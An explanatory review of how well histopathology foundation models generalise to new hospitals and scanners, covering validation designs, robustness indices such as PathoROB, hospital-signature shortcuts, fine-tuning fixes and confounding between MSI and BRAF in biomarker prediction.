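Many datasets combine slides from several hospitals. If researchers split the slides at random, every hospital appears in both the training and test sets. They can instead train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (Akebli and Della Mea, 2026) compared the two approaches for ten foundation models.

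The effect of the design depended on the task. For telling tumour from benign tissue on 499 bowel slides, leaving out a hospital or scanner changed AUROC by no more than one percentage point. The second task was to sort tiles from 583 breast slides into invasive epithelium, non-invasive epithelium, necrosis and everything else, scored by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right. Average F1 fell by 7 to 14 points on hospitals left out of training and by 14 to 20 points on scanners left out. Mistaking non-invasive epithelium for invasive can change a patient's stage and treatment. With the encoder Phikon-v2, the share of non-invasive tiles misclassified this way rose from 3.9% to 24.4% on new hospitals and 30.4% on new scanners. With Virchow2, it rose from 2.8% to 8.2% on new hospitals and 14.1% on new scanners.

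The F1 figures may exaggerate how much harder new scanners are than new hospitals. One of the seven scanners had supplied no invasive tiles, so its F1 for invasive tissue would be zero if the model labelled even one tile invasive by mistake. If the other six scanners averaged 0.8, that zero would lower the overall average by 11 points. The reported F1 for invasive tissue fell 10 to 14 points more on new scanners than on new hospitals. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it fell by 4 to 9 points on new hospitals and 6 to 11 on new scanners.

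If a dataset doesn't record which hospital each slide came from, researchers can approximate a test on unseen hospitals by grouping tiles with similar embeddings and holding out a group. When Yajnik and colleagues did this, average AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.23, depending on the dataset. They link the largest fall to a dataset whose ordinary split had put tiles from the same patients in both the training and test sets. That overlap inflated the original score, which explains part of the fall. The groups also may not match hospitals, since tiles that show the same organ can look alike.

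Even when the hospitals are recorded, this design often can't separate their effects from those of their equipment. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) uses slides from two Spanish hospitals with one scanner each. The design also tests a training method rather than the particular model a hospital buys, because each round produces a new model.

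### A fixed model at new hospitals

External validation tests a trained model, unchanged, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The sarcoma researchers came close to this. They trained models on slides from one London hospital and tested them on 813 other slides from 74 institutions, although the London hospital had stained a few of these. Accuracy, averaged over the 14 diagnoses, fell from 0.939 to 0.842 for UNI-v2, from 0.932 to 0.869 for TITAN, and from 0.821 to 0.466 for ResNet50, an older type of network. TITAN replaced UNI-v2 as the best model. All the slides went through the same model of scanner, so the drop reflects differences in tissue preparation and patients.

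The largest body of external evidence is on prostate grading. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models*, report on more than 100,000 biopsy cores from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries, including the training data. Their single-task model, which Ji and colleagues call GleasonAI, matched and sometimes beat two foundation models, and its results varied less between scanners. In the larger of Ji and colleagues' two test sets, its weighted kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 across 14 Swedish regions. On malignant cores alone, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, partly because some regions had few cancers.

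Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested the model and the two it was compared with on every eligible biopsy that one Iraqi hospital had diagnosed over about eleven years. Weighted kappa averaged 0.801 between models and pathologists and 0.799 between pathologists. The single-task model correctly classified 97.1% of the malignant slides and 94.5% of the benign ones, while the UNI-based model correctly classified only 85.4% of the benign ones.

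That UNI-based model had a kappa of 0.788 against the main Iraqi pathologist, far above the 0.247 that Gustafsson and Rantalainen found with the same encoder. The most obvious difference is that Gustafsson and Rantalainen used training slides from one Dutch hospital and one make of scanner, while the other model's came from several laboratories and scanners in Sweden and Norway. The test sets and training details differed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Gustafsson and Rantalainen also found that when they replaced even a small part of the Dutch training slides with Swedish ones, the model performed almost as well as one trained only on Swedish slides. They point out that this may show adaptation to the Swedish hospital more than an ability to handle new ones, which would take a third hospital to test.

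Many external tests are much smaller. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* reports a test on 150 slides, in which the software cleared 38 of the 41 benign ones. That is 93%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%.

*Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, sorting brain tumours into 102 subtypes that doctors normally identify by DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. Jin and colleagues trained the model, Hetairos, in Heidelberg and tested it on slides from other hospitals on four continents. Hetairos also gives a confidence score for its first choice, and they call any score above 0.5 high.

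| | Heidelberg | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correct subtype among first three | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Share of cases with high confidence | 70% | 55% |
| First choice correct, high confidence | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| First choice correct, low confidence | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed within either confidence group. If only the shares of high- and low-confidence cases had changed, overall accuracy would have been 0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.46, or 0.69, so nearly all of the fall came from having more low-confidence cases. A hospital that sends those cases for molecular testing anyway would mostly see more tests, with little change in the error rate among high-confidence cases. The external figures cover 1,796 slides on which the methylation test gave a clear result, so they leave out tumours that the test could not clearly classify.

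### Finding out why performance fell

A model may score lower at a new hospital because it misreads the images, the cases are harder, the local pathologists grade differently, or the cut-off is set too high or too low. Each cause has a different remedy, and only the first calls for a better model.

Case mix alone can lower a score, as it did for the CAMELYON16 readers, whose test contained unusually many small metastases. To check for this, researchers compare results within each type of case, or resample the cases so that both hospitals have the same mix. Ji and colleagues did this for grade, and the agreement between regions held. Gustafsson and Rantalainen gave both hospitals equal numbers of every grade, and most of the drop remained. They also trained and tested within the Dutch hospital on deliberately different mixes of grades, and this lowered the score only slightly. In Jin and colleagues'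 study, confidence fell for 59 of 79 tumour types, so a different mix of types can't be the whole explanation. These checks can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a specialist centre receiving the more confusing examples of each type.

Case mix also affects some measures more than others. Weighted kappa can be written as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average squared disagreement and $D_e$ is the average expected by chance. With $D_o$ at 0.4, kappa is 0.90 if $D_e$ is 4, but only 0.80 if the hospital's grades are closer together and $D_e$ is 2. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* lists a prostate model from India whose accuracy fell from 89.4% on Indian slides to 85.3% on Dutch slides and 83.1% on Swedish ones, while its kappa rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and 0.93. Differences in the spread of grades could explain the rise in kappa.

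Differences in labelling are harder to rule out. In PANDA, one uropathologist graded the Swedish slides and other people graded the Dutch ones, so part of Gustafsson and Rantalainen's drop may come from the graders. The graders are unlikely to account for most of it, since uropathologists usually agree far better than a kappa of 0.247. Having several pathologists grade the same slides without seeing the model's answers would test this directly. Muhammad Ali and colleagues did this for the worst errors, in which a model called a benign slide grade group 2 or higher, or the reverse. They gave a third pathologist the nine slides on which at least two of the three models had made such an error. The new reading removed four of the single-task model's five errors on these slides and eight of the UNI-based model's nine. According to this pathologist, then, most of the apparent mistakes were problems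 with the labels, but the pathologist works at a hospital that had supplied training data. The review could only improve the models' results, because nobody reread slides on which the models and the first two pathologists might all have been wrong. Jin and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using a molecular test as the reference standard.

A badly placed cut-off is the easiest fault to repair. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for cancers and −2 for benign slides. With a cut-off of 0, the model misses 2.3% of cancers. At a new hospital, a paler stain lowers every score by 1. The slides keep their order, so AUROC stays at 0.998, but the model now misses 15.9% of cancers. Moving the cut-off to −1 restores the original error rates. A change in sensitivity or specificity without a change in AUROC therefore suggests a problem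 with the cut-off, whereas a fall in AUROC among comparable cases with reliable labels suggests a problem with the images. In Akebli and Della Mea's breast results, AUROC fell by less than 4 points while F1 fell by up to 20, which partly fits the first pattern. Adjusting the cut-offs on some slides from the new hospital and testing on others would show how much of the loss is recoverable.

Scores that a model presents as probabilities can go wrong even if the images look the same. A model is calibrated if, among slides it gives an 80% chance of cancer, 80% are cancer. A change in the share of cancers breaks this. If the share goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else changes, the correct odds are

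$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

For a model calibrated where half the slides show cancer, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Where one slide in ten shows cancer, the same score means odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. If the scores are still wrong after correcting for the share of cancers, something else has changed. Ji and colleagues found that GleasonAI overestimates the probability of cancer, which they attribute to a design that favours sensitivity. Its grades don't depend on this estimate, but a hospital wanting to sort its queue by risk or report the estimate to doctors would have to consider how it behaves on local slides.

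### From five hospitals to a sixth

Ji and colleagues tested 10,366 cores, but the number of hospitals matters more for predicting performance at another hospital. The arithmetic for slides with no misses also applies to hospitals, so success at all five hospitals tested is compatible with failure at up to 45% of all hospitals ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Success at 14 out of 14 lowers that limit to 19%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 out of 59. Testing more slides at the same five hospitals makes each hospital's result more certain but doesn't change the 45% limit.

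A network's sensitivity at a new hospital is less certain than its average across hospitals. If sensitivity at five hospitals averages 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 92.5% to 97.5%, but the 95% prediction interval for one new hospital is 89% to 100%. A buyer should therefore ask for each hospital's result, especially the lowest.

These calculations assume that researchers picked the hospitals at random, which they seldom do. Hospitals that take part in studies tend to have scanners, research staff and links to the developers. Researchers can partly make up for this by choosing sites that differ in scanner, staining protocol, patients and type of hospital. The same scanner should appear at more than one site to separate its effect from the hospital's. Ji and colleagues' 14 regions varied in tissue preparation, but one scanner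 model digitised all the slides and one pathologist set the reference standard. For a buyer outside Scandinavia, the single Iraqi hospital is probably more informative than a fifteenth Swedish region would be. However, the team recut that hospital's slides because the old stain had faded, and scanned them in Sweden, so the study didn't test the hospital's own scanning.

Researchers also need to choose the sites before seeing any results, because if they can drop a hospital afterwards, the remaining successes mean little. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a published plan for a prostate study, notes that tests of diagnostic AI often lack both a preregistered protocol and rigorous sampling of outside patients. Ji and colleagues fixed their main analyses in advance, as did Muhammad Ali and colleagues.

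The best evidence about a sixth hospital comes from its own slides. With 200 consecutive cancers, the hospital could measure a sensitivity of 95% to within about 3 percentage points, provided it hadn't used the same slides to adjust the cut-off. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest that laboratories also measure how much their stain varies between batches, reagent lots and scanners, then test the model at the extremes of that range. The laboratory can then use those measurements as a baseline to notice when a new reagent or scanner takes its slides outside the tested range.

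## Checking whether the model relies on which hospital a slide came from

Good results at new hospitals don't rule out a shortcut, so researchers also test for particular cues. One is the *hospital signature*, the traces that cutting, staining and scanning leave in a slide image. Researchers can measure fairly easily whether a network's embeddings contain this signature, and those of pathology foundation models almost always do. It is more important, but harder, to establish whether a diagnosis depends on it.

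### Early evidence from X-rays and a cancer archive

Concern that models rely on which hospital an image came from grew first in radiology. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital system worked as well in another, and found that performance varied (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*).

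DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe a starker case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays, and found that the networks relied on confounders instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame how developers had collected the training images, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. For example, if the positive images come from one source and the negative ones from another, a network can score perfectly by recognising the source. They also warn that testing on outside data isn't enough to rule out such shortcuts.

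Researchers can check a dataset for this problem before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* does this with "detective" networks, each aimed at one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both potential shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

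In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied how these signatures affect the accuracy and bias of deep networks in pathology. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides from many institutions. Some institutions did not supply every type of cancer, so a network that recognises the institution can narrow down the diagnosis from that alone.

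### The robustness index

Foundation models made the question more pressing, because many diagnostic models can inherit a signature from one shared encoder. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a way to compare encoders without training a diagnostic model at all. For each tile, they find the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings. They then count how many of these neighbours share the tile's biological class and how many come from the same medical centre. If tile $i$ has class $y_i$ and centre $c_i$, the *robustness index* is

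$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)},$$

where $j$ runs over the tile's $k = 50$ nearest neighbours and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If a tile from a breast cancer slide has 50 neighbours, of which 30 are also from breast cancer slides and 40 are from the same centre as the tile, its ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The centre therefore has more influence than the disease on which images the encoder treats as similar to this tile. The index adds up each count over all tiles before dividing, so it isn't an average of these ratios.

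De Jong and colleagues tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 TCGA tiles from five cancers and five centres. The archive had slides for 20 of the 25 cancer-centre combinations, and they took ten tiles from each of ten slides per combination. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1. The researchers also trained logistic regression classifiers to identify the centre or the cancer type from an embedding.

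| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy on centre | Accuracy on cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |

Of these five, Phikon-v2 had the lowest index and the highest accuracy on cancer type. De Jong and colleagues suspect that such accuracy may rest partly on recognising the centre. In this dataset the centre alone is a poor guide to cancer type, since guessing one cancer for all tiles from a centre gets at most 25% right, no better than calling every tile breast cancer. Recognising the centre could still help an encoder rule out cancers that the centre hadn't supplied. They also describe five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they kept each slide's tiles in the same fold. If they didn't, an encoder that recognises individual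 slides would do better on both tasks, which could also explain the accuracy.

The index also means little without an accuracy figure beside it. Two tiles picked at random from this dataset have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so an encoder that arranged the tiles at random would score about 1, well above Phikon-v2.

### PathoROB and the tiles it leaves out

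Kömen, de Jong and colleagues developed the index into PathoROB, a public benchmark that they published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work with the company Aignostics, PathoROB contains about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. Its index leaves out neighbours that share both class and hospital with a tile, and those that share neither, because they don't show which of the two made the embeddings similar. It uses only the other two kinds:

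$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

$SO$ counts neighbours of the same class from other hospitals, and $OS$ counts neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. The index runs from 0, where hospital dominates, to 1, where biology dominates. Of the breast cancer tile's 50 neighbours, 30 share its class and 40 share its hospital, so at least 20 must share both. If exactly 20 do, $SO$ is 10 and $OS$ is 20, and the index is 10/30, or 0.33. If 28 do, $SO$ is 2 and $OS$ is 12, and the index is 2/14, or 0.14. The older ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

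BIFOLD reports that all 20 foundation models it tested had robustness deficits, and that classifiers could identify a tile's hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. Large models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. Yajnik and colleagues found that robustness to altered images stopped improving beyond a certain model size. The two results fit together only loosely, but the studies measured different things.

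Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, object that the revised index silently drops many tiles. PathoROB sets the number of neighbours, $k$, to the value that best predicts the biological class. For its lymph-node tiles, which come from two Dutch hospitals, $k$ is only 11, and 86% to 93% of those neighbours share both the tile's class and its hospital. A tile counts towards the score only if at least one neighbour shares its class or its hospital but not both. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of the lymph-node tiles count, so two encoders' scores may be based on largely different tiles. The problem is much smaller in the other two datasets they examined, where at least 67% of tiles count in one and at least 99% in the other.

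They propose a margin that every tile receives. For each tile, it takes the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals and the five nearest of other classes from the same hospital, however far away they are. If the average distances to the two groups are $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$, the margin is

$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

With distances of 0.20 and 0.30, the margin is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. A negative margin means different tissue from the same hospital is closer than the same tissue from another hospital.

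On the lymph-node tiles, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Despite their equal medians, 12.9% of tiles had a zero or negative margin with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. The average margin over the worst tenth of tiles was negative for all 20 encoders on all three datasets.

The criticism makes little difference to choosing between encoders, because the margin and PathoROB's index rank the 20 encoders in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95). The order by median margin also changed little from one dataset to another (0.88 to 0.92). The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on the lymph-node tiles and first on both other datasets. The scores varied far more. UNI's index, for example, was 0.11 on lymph nodes but 0.88 on oesophageal tissue. Results from one organ are therefore a good guide to how encoders will rank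 on another, but not to how high they will score.

An encoder can also score higher on the index despite being worse at the medical task. DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs rather than slides, scored 0.56 on the lymph-node tiles, far above UNI. But a nearest-neighbour classifier recognised tumour with 91.9% accuracy using DINOv2-B's embeddings, compared with 98.2% using UNI's. Measures that ignore biology are more prone to this problem. Meseguer and colleagues propose one that scores only how tightly embeddings cluster by hospital, so random embeddings would do very well on it.

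### Why a readable signature need not affect the diagnosis

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $g$ for how disordered the glands are and $h$ for the hospital. A diagnostic model computes the score $w_g g + w_h h$, with weights learned in training. Anyone can read the hospital from $h$, but if $w_h$ is zero, the hospital has no effect on the diagnosis. Training will push $w_h$ away from zero if hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training slides. Whether the model relies on the hospital therefore depends on those slides as well as on the encoder.

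Grisi and colleagues repeated a PathoROB experiment that separates whether the hospital can be read from an encoder's embeddings from whether a classifier relies on it. They kept each encoder frozen and trained simple classifiers on sets of equal size, changing only how strongly hospital and diagnosis were associated. They measured the association with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. With two hospitals and two equally common diagnoses, a $V$ of 0.5 means that cancer makes up 75% of one hospital's slides and 25% of the other's. The test slides were always balanced. Because each encoder's embeddings stayed the same, the hospital was just as readable at $V = 0$ as at $V = 1$. Performance still fell as $V$ rose, which is evidence that the classifiers relied on the hospital.

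To compare encoders, Grisi and colleagues express the fall as a share of the accuracy above chance. On a yes-or-no task, where chance is 0.5, going from 0.95 to 0.80 loses 0.15 of the 0.45 above chance, or a third. They measured this loss for four encoders that produce one embedding per slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from PANDA's Dutch and Swedish hospitals. Averaged over the whole range of $V$, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. MOOZY's pretraining data included PANDA slides, which may have helped it.

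BIFOLD gives an example of how such a loss can affect one image. A model that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal.

Among 20 tile encoders, those with higher median margins lost less. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 for test tiles from hospitals seen in training, and between 0.64 and 0.85 for tiles from other hospitals. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well. Both measures therefore help estimate how easily a model built on an encoder would learn a hospital shortcut if its training slides contained one, but they cannot establish whether a particular finished model learned one.

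De Jong and colleagues examined their models' mistakes and found more direct evidence that the models relied on the centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a tile the most common label among its neighbours, so neighbours with the wrong label cause its errors. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre played no part, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The evidence is weaker for logistic regression, which can give little weight to some numbers in the embedding. It more often misclassified the tiles on which the centre had misled the nearest-neighbour classifier, but some of these may be hard to classify anyway.

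In a small prostate study, the encoder whose embeddings best revealed which slide a tile came from was also the most accurate at classifying tissue on unseen slides. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) took 2,770 tiles from nine slides, each from a different patient at the same Dutch hospital. Using embeddings from seven encoders, they could identify a tile's slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. They also trained classifiers to tell benign tissue and Gleason patterns apart on eight slides and tested them on the ninth. HistoEncoder, which had been pretrained on prostate tissue, scored highest on both tasks, with 90.3% accuracy for slide identity and 59.7% for tissue on unseen slides, against 47% to 52% for the other encoders on the tissue task.

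That comparison isn't entirely fair, since only HistoEncoder processed the larger tiles, and nine slides are very few. Because every slide came from a different patient, what identifies a slide is also partly biological. All seven classifiers did 20 to 27 points better when they trained and tested on the same slide, but differences between patients' tumours would produce a gap even in a model that used no technical cue. Still, the encoder with the most recognisable slides also graded new slides best, so a buyer who rejected it for that recognisability would have lost the best grader.

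### Removing the signature

Developers can try to reduce a model's reliance on the source hospital by changing the image, the embedding or the encoder. *Stain normalisation* changes the image by recolouring each slide to match a reference slide. It does not correct for differences in scanner resolution or file compression, and it can remove colour differences that help diagnosis. Ebbert and Della Corte found that slide identity remained highly readable after stain normalisation, and even after they converted the tiles to greyscale. Much of the identifying information therefore lies in texture and structure.

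*Batch correction* adjusts the embeddings using statistics from each hospital. The simplest version subtracts the hospital's average embedding from all of its tiles. This works well if the hospitals have the same mix of cases, but otherwise it also removes some of the disease signal. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign tissue, plus an offset for the hospital. If 80% of the tiles at hospital A and 20% at hospital B show cancer, subtracting the averages removes the offsets, but it also moves cancer at A to 0.2 and benign tissue at B to −0.2, so the gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove a centre's influence after pretraining, because patients as well as slides differ between centres. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction but, according to Ebbert and Della Corte, could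 not eliminate the drop in performance across centres.

The third option is to retrain the encoder itself. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from the company Waiv, did this for ten foundation models and raised PathoROB's index for every one, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. The size of the gain varied a great deal:

| Encoder | Index before | Index after |
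|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 |

Their analysis of Phikon-v2 also suggests that the hospital signature in its embeddings came mostly from the scanners. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals formed three clusters. Three hospitals that used the same model of scanner shared one cluster, and the other two, each with a different scanner, had their own. After fine-tuning, the hospitals mixed and the tiles clustered by whether they contained tumour. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

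Filiot and colleagues also report that performance on three other benchmarks rose by 43%, but this figure is the average improvement in the encoders' summed rankings. The underlying scores changed much less. The average over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and on the one task that used PANDA's prostate grades, weighted kappa averaged 0.96 both before and after. As they acknowledge, the index doesn't directly measure how well a diagnostic model holds up under distribution shift. A hospital would still want a test on data from new hospitals, like Gustafsson and Rantalainen's, run with the encoder before and after fine-tuning.

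Other developers can't easily check or reuse the procedure, because the paper has no method section. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points this out and offers an open alternative called SPECTRA. It uses sections of 46 tissue types that other researchers had stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners, with the images aligned so that each location appears in every version. Training takes 900 locations in one version and the same 900 in another. For each tile in the first set, the encoder has to pick out its counterpart in the second. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising either is no help. In its simplest form, the quantity that training reduces is

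$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embedding of tile $i$ in the first version and that of tile $j$ in the second, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the most similar wrong candidates affect the loss. The loss is small when each tile is much more similar to its counterpart than to any other candidate.

SPECTRA raised PathoROB's index for all seven encoders tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37. SPECTRA's developers had used that index to decide when to stop training, so this result somewhat overstates the improvement. Average AUROC over 38 other slide-level tasks is better evidence, and it also rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. Average calibration got worse for four of the seven, so a developer who switches to a fine-tuned encoder should recheck the diagnostic model's probabilities. Bøe, Kleppe and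 colleagues (2026) likewise found fewer signs of dataset-specific information after retraining with heavily altered images (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*).

In one of SPECTRA's tests, on a set of tiles from TCGA, the fine-tuned encoders did worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. This might be good news, because an encoder that no longer recognises institutions can't use them as a shortcut to guess the cancer. It might also mean that fine-tuning removed useful biological information. Neighbouring sections contain slightly different cells, and training the encoder to treat them as identical could teach it to ignore real differences. The developers say that their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. It would help to repeat the comparison on tiles chosen so that every institution supplies every cancer in equal numbers.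 The shortcut is useless there, so any remaining loss would point to missing biological information.

### What would show that a finished model uses the signature

A hospital considering a finished product can start with the training data. The developer should be able to supply a table of slide counts by laboratory, diagnosis and scanner. If the proportions of diagnoses are similar across laboratories, recognising the laboratory would have helped the model little during training. If one laboratory supplied most of the cancers, the model could have learned to associate that laboratory's slides with cancer, though it may not have done so.

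The next check is to compare the model's errors across laboratories. A model that uses the signature should raise more false alarms on benign slides from the cancer-rich laboratory and miss more cancers from the others. Suppose it flags 12% of benign slides from the cancer-rich laboratory and 4% from another, and misses 2% of cancers from the first and 6% from the second. These errors fit the expected pattern, but the cancer-rich laboratory may also receive more benign tissue that mimics cancer, so the comparison has to use similar cases. It also requires a record of which laboratory each slide came from. Grisi and colleagues note the same limit for their margin, which can't detect a confounder that nobody has labelled.

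Changing the signature while keeping the tissue the same gives stronger evidence. Rescanning slides on another scanner changes the scanner's signature, and having another laboratory stain neighbouring sections changes the stain's. The direction in which the scores move matters more than how far they move. If the laboratory with the higher share of cancer slides used scanner A, a model that relies on the scanner should give higher cancer scores to scans from A, for both benign and malignant slides. If A's images are just harder to read, scores should move towards the middle, up for benign slides and down for malignant ones. Muhammad Ali and colleagues' three prostate models gave nearly the same grades whichever of three scanners had produced the image, but that result doesn't rule out reliance on signatures from fixation, cutting or staining.

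Scanner A could still raise scores for a reason other than a learned association between the scanner and malignancy, such as making nuclei look darker and therefore more malignant. A developer can find out by retraining the model on slides in which that association is absent or reversed. If scanner A then stops raising the scores, or starts lowering them, the original model had learned the association from its training slides. The developer can also test whether the model relies on the scanner without retraining it, by suppressing scanner-related features inside the finished model.

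## Checking whether the model detects the target or a correlated trait

A shortcut can also come from the disease itself. Tumours with one trait often have another, and a network trained to find the first may learn to find the second instead. Because the link is biological, the shortcut can keep working at a new hospital, and rescanning the slides won't expose it. The risk is greatest for networks that predict a *biomarker*, a measurable property of a tumour such as a gene mutation, from an ordinary H&E slide. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviews 110 studies of such networks for cancers of the digestive system and liver alone.

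### BRAF mutation and microsatellite instability

The *BRAF* gene encodes a protein that relays growth signals inside the cell. In some bowel cancers, a mutation called V600E keeps the protein switched on. *Microsatellite instability* (MSI) is a different fault. Microsatellites are stretches of DNA where a sequence of one to six letters repeats. Cells often miscopy them, and a repair system normally corrects the errors. In tumours with MSI, this system has failed, so mutations build up. Tumours with a working repair system are called microsatellite stable.

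The two faults often occur together. *Targeting BRAF V600E in metastatic colorectal cancer* explains that MSI usually arises when chemical marks on the DNA silence a repair gene during a patient's life, and that about 60% of tumours with a repair gene silenced this way also have the BRAF mutation. Tumours with either fault tend to look alike, with pools of mucus, poorly formed glands and many immune cells. But MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy, while doctors treat BRAF-mutated tumours with drugs that block the overactive signal.

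An invented example shows how far a network could get by recognising only MSI. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 bowel tumours:

| | MSI | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| BRAF not mutated | 100 | 800 | 900 |

The network gives every MSI tumour a high score for BRAF mutation and every stable tumour a low one. AUROC compares each mutated tumour with each unmutated one, for a total of 90,000 pairs. In 48,000 of them (60 × 800), the mutated tumour has MSI and the unmutated one doesn't, so the network ranks them correctly. In 4,000 (40 × 100), the reverse is true and the network ranks them incorrectly. In the other 38,000, both tumours have the same MSI status and so the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (48,000 + 19,000)/90,000, or about 0.74.

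The network gives every MSI tumour the same score, so its AUROC for BRAF within that group is 0.5. The same holds within the stable tumours. Splitting the cases by a second trait is called *stratified testing*, and here it shows that the network predicts BRAF only through its link with MSI.

A network with a slight ability to detect BRAF itself would score higher. If it ranked 65% of the 38,000 same-status pairs correctly and the rest as before, its overall AUROC would be 0.81. A buyer who saw only that figure might not guess that most of the score above chance came from MSI.

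Real counts give a similar result. *BRAFV600E Mutation and Its Association with Clinicopathological Features of Colorectal Cancer* pools seven studies, in which 137 of 352 MSI tumours and 127 of 1,371 stable tumours had the mutation. A perfect MSI detector would score 0.69 at predicting BRAF mutation in those patients.

The link between MSI and the BRAF mutation also varies between groups of patients. *Toward a Molecular Classification of Colorectal Cancer* reports that the share of MSI tumours with the mutation ranges from 13% to 78% between studies. One reason is Lynch syndrome, an inherited repair fault that causes MSI, almost always without the BRAF mutation. If 16% of tumours had MSI and 8% of stable tumours had the mutation, the MSI detector would score 0.80 for BRAF at the top of that range and 0.54 at the bottom. The same network could therefore do well in external validation at a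 hospital with few Lynch patients and be nearly useless at a clinic for hereditary cancer.

### Stratified tests on 8,221 patients

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for this problem in data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining). They compared real models with an ideal one. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes the ideal model as predicting a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue.

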